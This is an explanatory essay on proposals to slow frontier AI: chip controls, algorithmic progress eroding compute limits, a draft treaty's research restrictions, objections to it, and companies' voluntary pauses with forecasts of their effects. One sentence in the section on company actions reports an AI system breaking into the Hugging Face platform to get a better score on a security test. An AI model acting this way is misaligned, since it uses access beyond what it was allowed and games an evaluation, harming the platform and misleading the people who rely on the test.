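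Chips are a better chokepoint than synthetic DNA because a dangerous order of DNA can be small and cheap, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Large data centers also need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips, but that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Their limit of 16 chips is well below the number they are confident anyone could detect.

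Controls on chips work best before a dangerous model exists. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

### How better methods erode a fixed limit

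A new training method may fit in a few pages, and others can use it as soon as they read them. Such methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability, so a fixed limit on computation allows increasingly capable models.

According to a 2024 estimate discussed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the computation needed for a given AI ability halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years, and a limit on computation set today would then allow abilities that now require eight times the limit.

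More recent estimates are mostly higher. One researcher's best guess, published by Epoch AI, is that the computation needed falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Halving time | Fall over two years | Time until 10²⁴ operations achieve what takes 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 4-fold | 6.6 years |
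| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 8-fold | 4.4 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 100-fold | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 2,500-fold | 1.2 years |

After two years at the 10-fold rate, the draft treaty would allow a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. After four years, someone could train such a model in a week on 16 uninspected chips.

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it at about 6-fold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be ten times higher. Companies often keep secret how much computation they use for training, and researchers disagree about how to measure ability.

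A limit on computation might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two changes in how developers build and train models account for most of that progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. If developers could not build larger models, they would gain less from such changes. But the paper's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the results may not hold at 100,000 times that scale. Developers could also improve small models by training them on the answers of today's large models, which the draft would leave in use.

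### The clauses on research and publication

Because of this erosion, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. The draft covers four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many small clusters or otherwise avoid the limits
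- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would class each project as controlled (monitored) or prohibited. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would set penalties for people who carried it out. AI research for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

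Checking compliance would be much harder than counting chips. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential. That is few enough to watch, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a different approach to AI, with ordinary computers, might escape notice.

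Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Interviewing a laboratory's staff reveals little if its AI agents come up with the ideas.

AI research can be restricted through access to chips, because researchers need them to test most of their ideas. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favors limiting how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could enforce the limit without reading anyone's papers, and it would apply equally to people and AI agents. Small experiments would still be possible, but they may not be enough if the biggest improvements show up only at large scale.

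### Objections to the treaty

The draft would give the United States and China a great deal of power. They would start as the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and they could use the tracking of researchers and chips against people they dislike. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold that power. That is a good reason to want some public control, but it doesn't show that this council is the right form. Countries outside the council would give up advanced AI under rules they could not change.

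Some countries might also refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore propose pressuring holdouts, beginning with sanctions and allowing sabotage or air strikes as a last resort. Attacks on a nuclear-armed country could cause a catastrophe, and the evidence used to justify one would often be uncertain, since a data center looks much the same whatever its chips are doing.

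Amodei rejects a pause and calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible, try to negotiate an agreement, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and no experiment has settled the question.

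The lost benefits could be large. The draft would keep today's models, but patients might wait longer for treatments that a more capable model would have found. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. These estimates are personal judgments, not measurements. Even a much lower risk would justify a long delay, but only if the delay reduced the risk.

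The clauses on research would be the hardest to defend in court. The draft cites the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons and the old export controls on encryption as precedents, but courts never settled whether either was constitutional. Scher and colleagues say precedents show only that a measure is possible, not that it works. The exemption for particular applications would also be hard to apply to mathematics. If a mathematician found a faster way to minimize a complicated function, airlines could use it to plan routes and AI companies could use it to train models. A ban on publishing it would restrict mathematics that has nothing to do with AI.

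Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue that if methods keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous AI, and governments would then have to monitor those too. That would be close to the surveillance Bostrom imagined in his vulnerable world hypothesis. If they are right about the danger, restricting thousands of specialists now would intrude on far fewer people. But the treaty might lead to both the research restrictions and the monitoring of home computers, since some research would probably continue in secret.

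### What companies have done on their own

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might slow down if the others did too, but would lose ground by slowing down alone. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which some OpenAI researchers signed. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the petition sought government support for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask for a ban. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had paused training after an AI system broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get a better score on a security test.

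In November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and no incident had prompted it, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said Anthropic would also, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days.

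Nobody can measure the effect of these steps yet, but forecasters have estimated it using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland reports estimates from the model, and Gould and Bostock (2026) used it to estimate the effect on superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Step | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
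| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work, and 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. The forecasts for the waits assume the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress. Delaying pretraining achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. The waits achieve more, but Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

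Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be a substantial loss for Anthropic, but a company can lose much of its lead without slowing the field, since its competitors keep working. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

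Others object to companies setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could protect its lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". It is hard for outsiders to verify a company's promise not to use a model for 14 days, though evaluators inside the company could.

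Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The US government has not adopted this proposal. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, encourages independent evaluation but is voluntary. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how capable a model may become.
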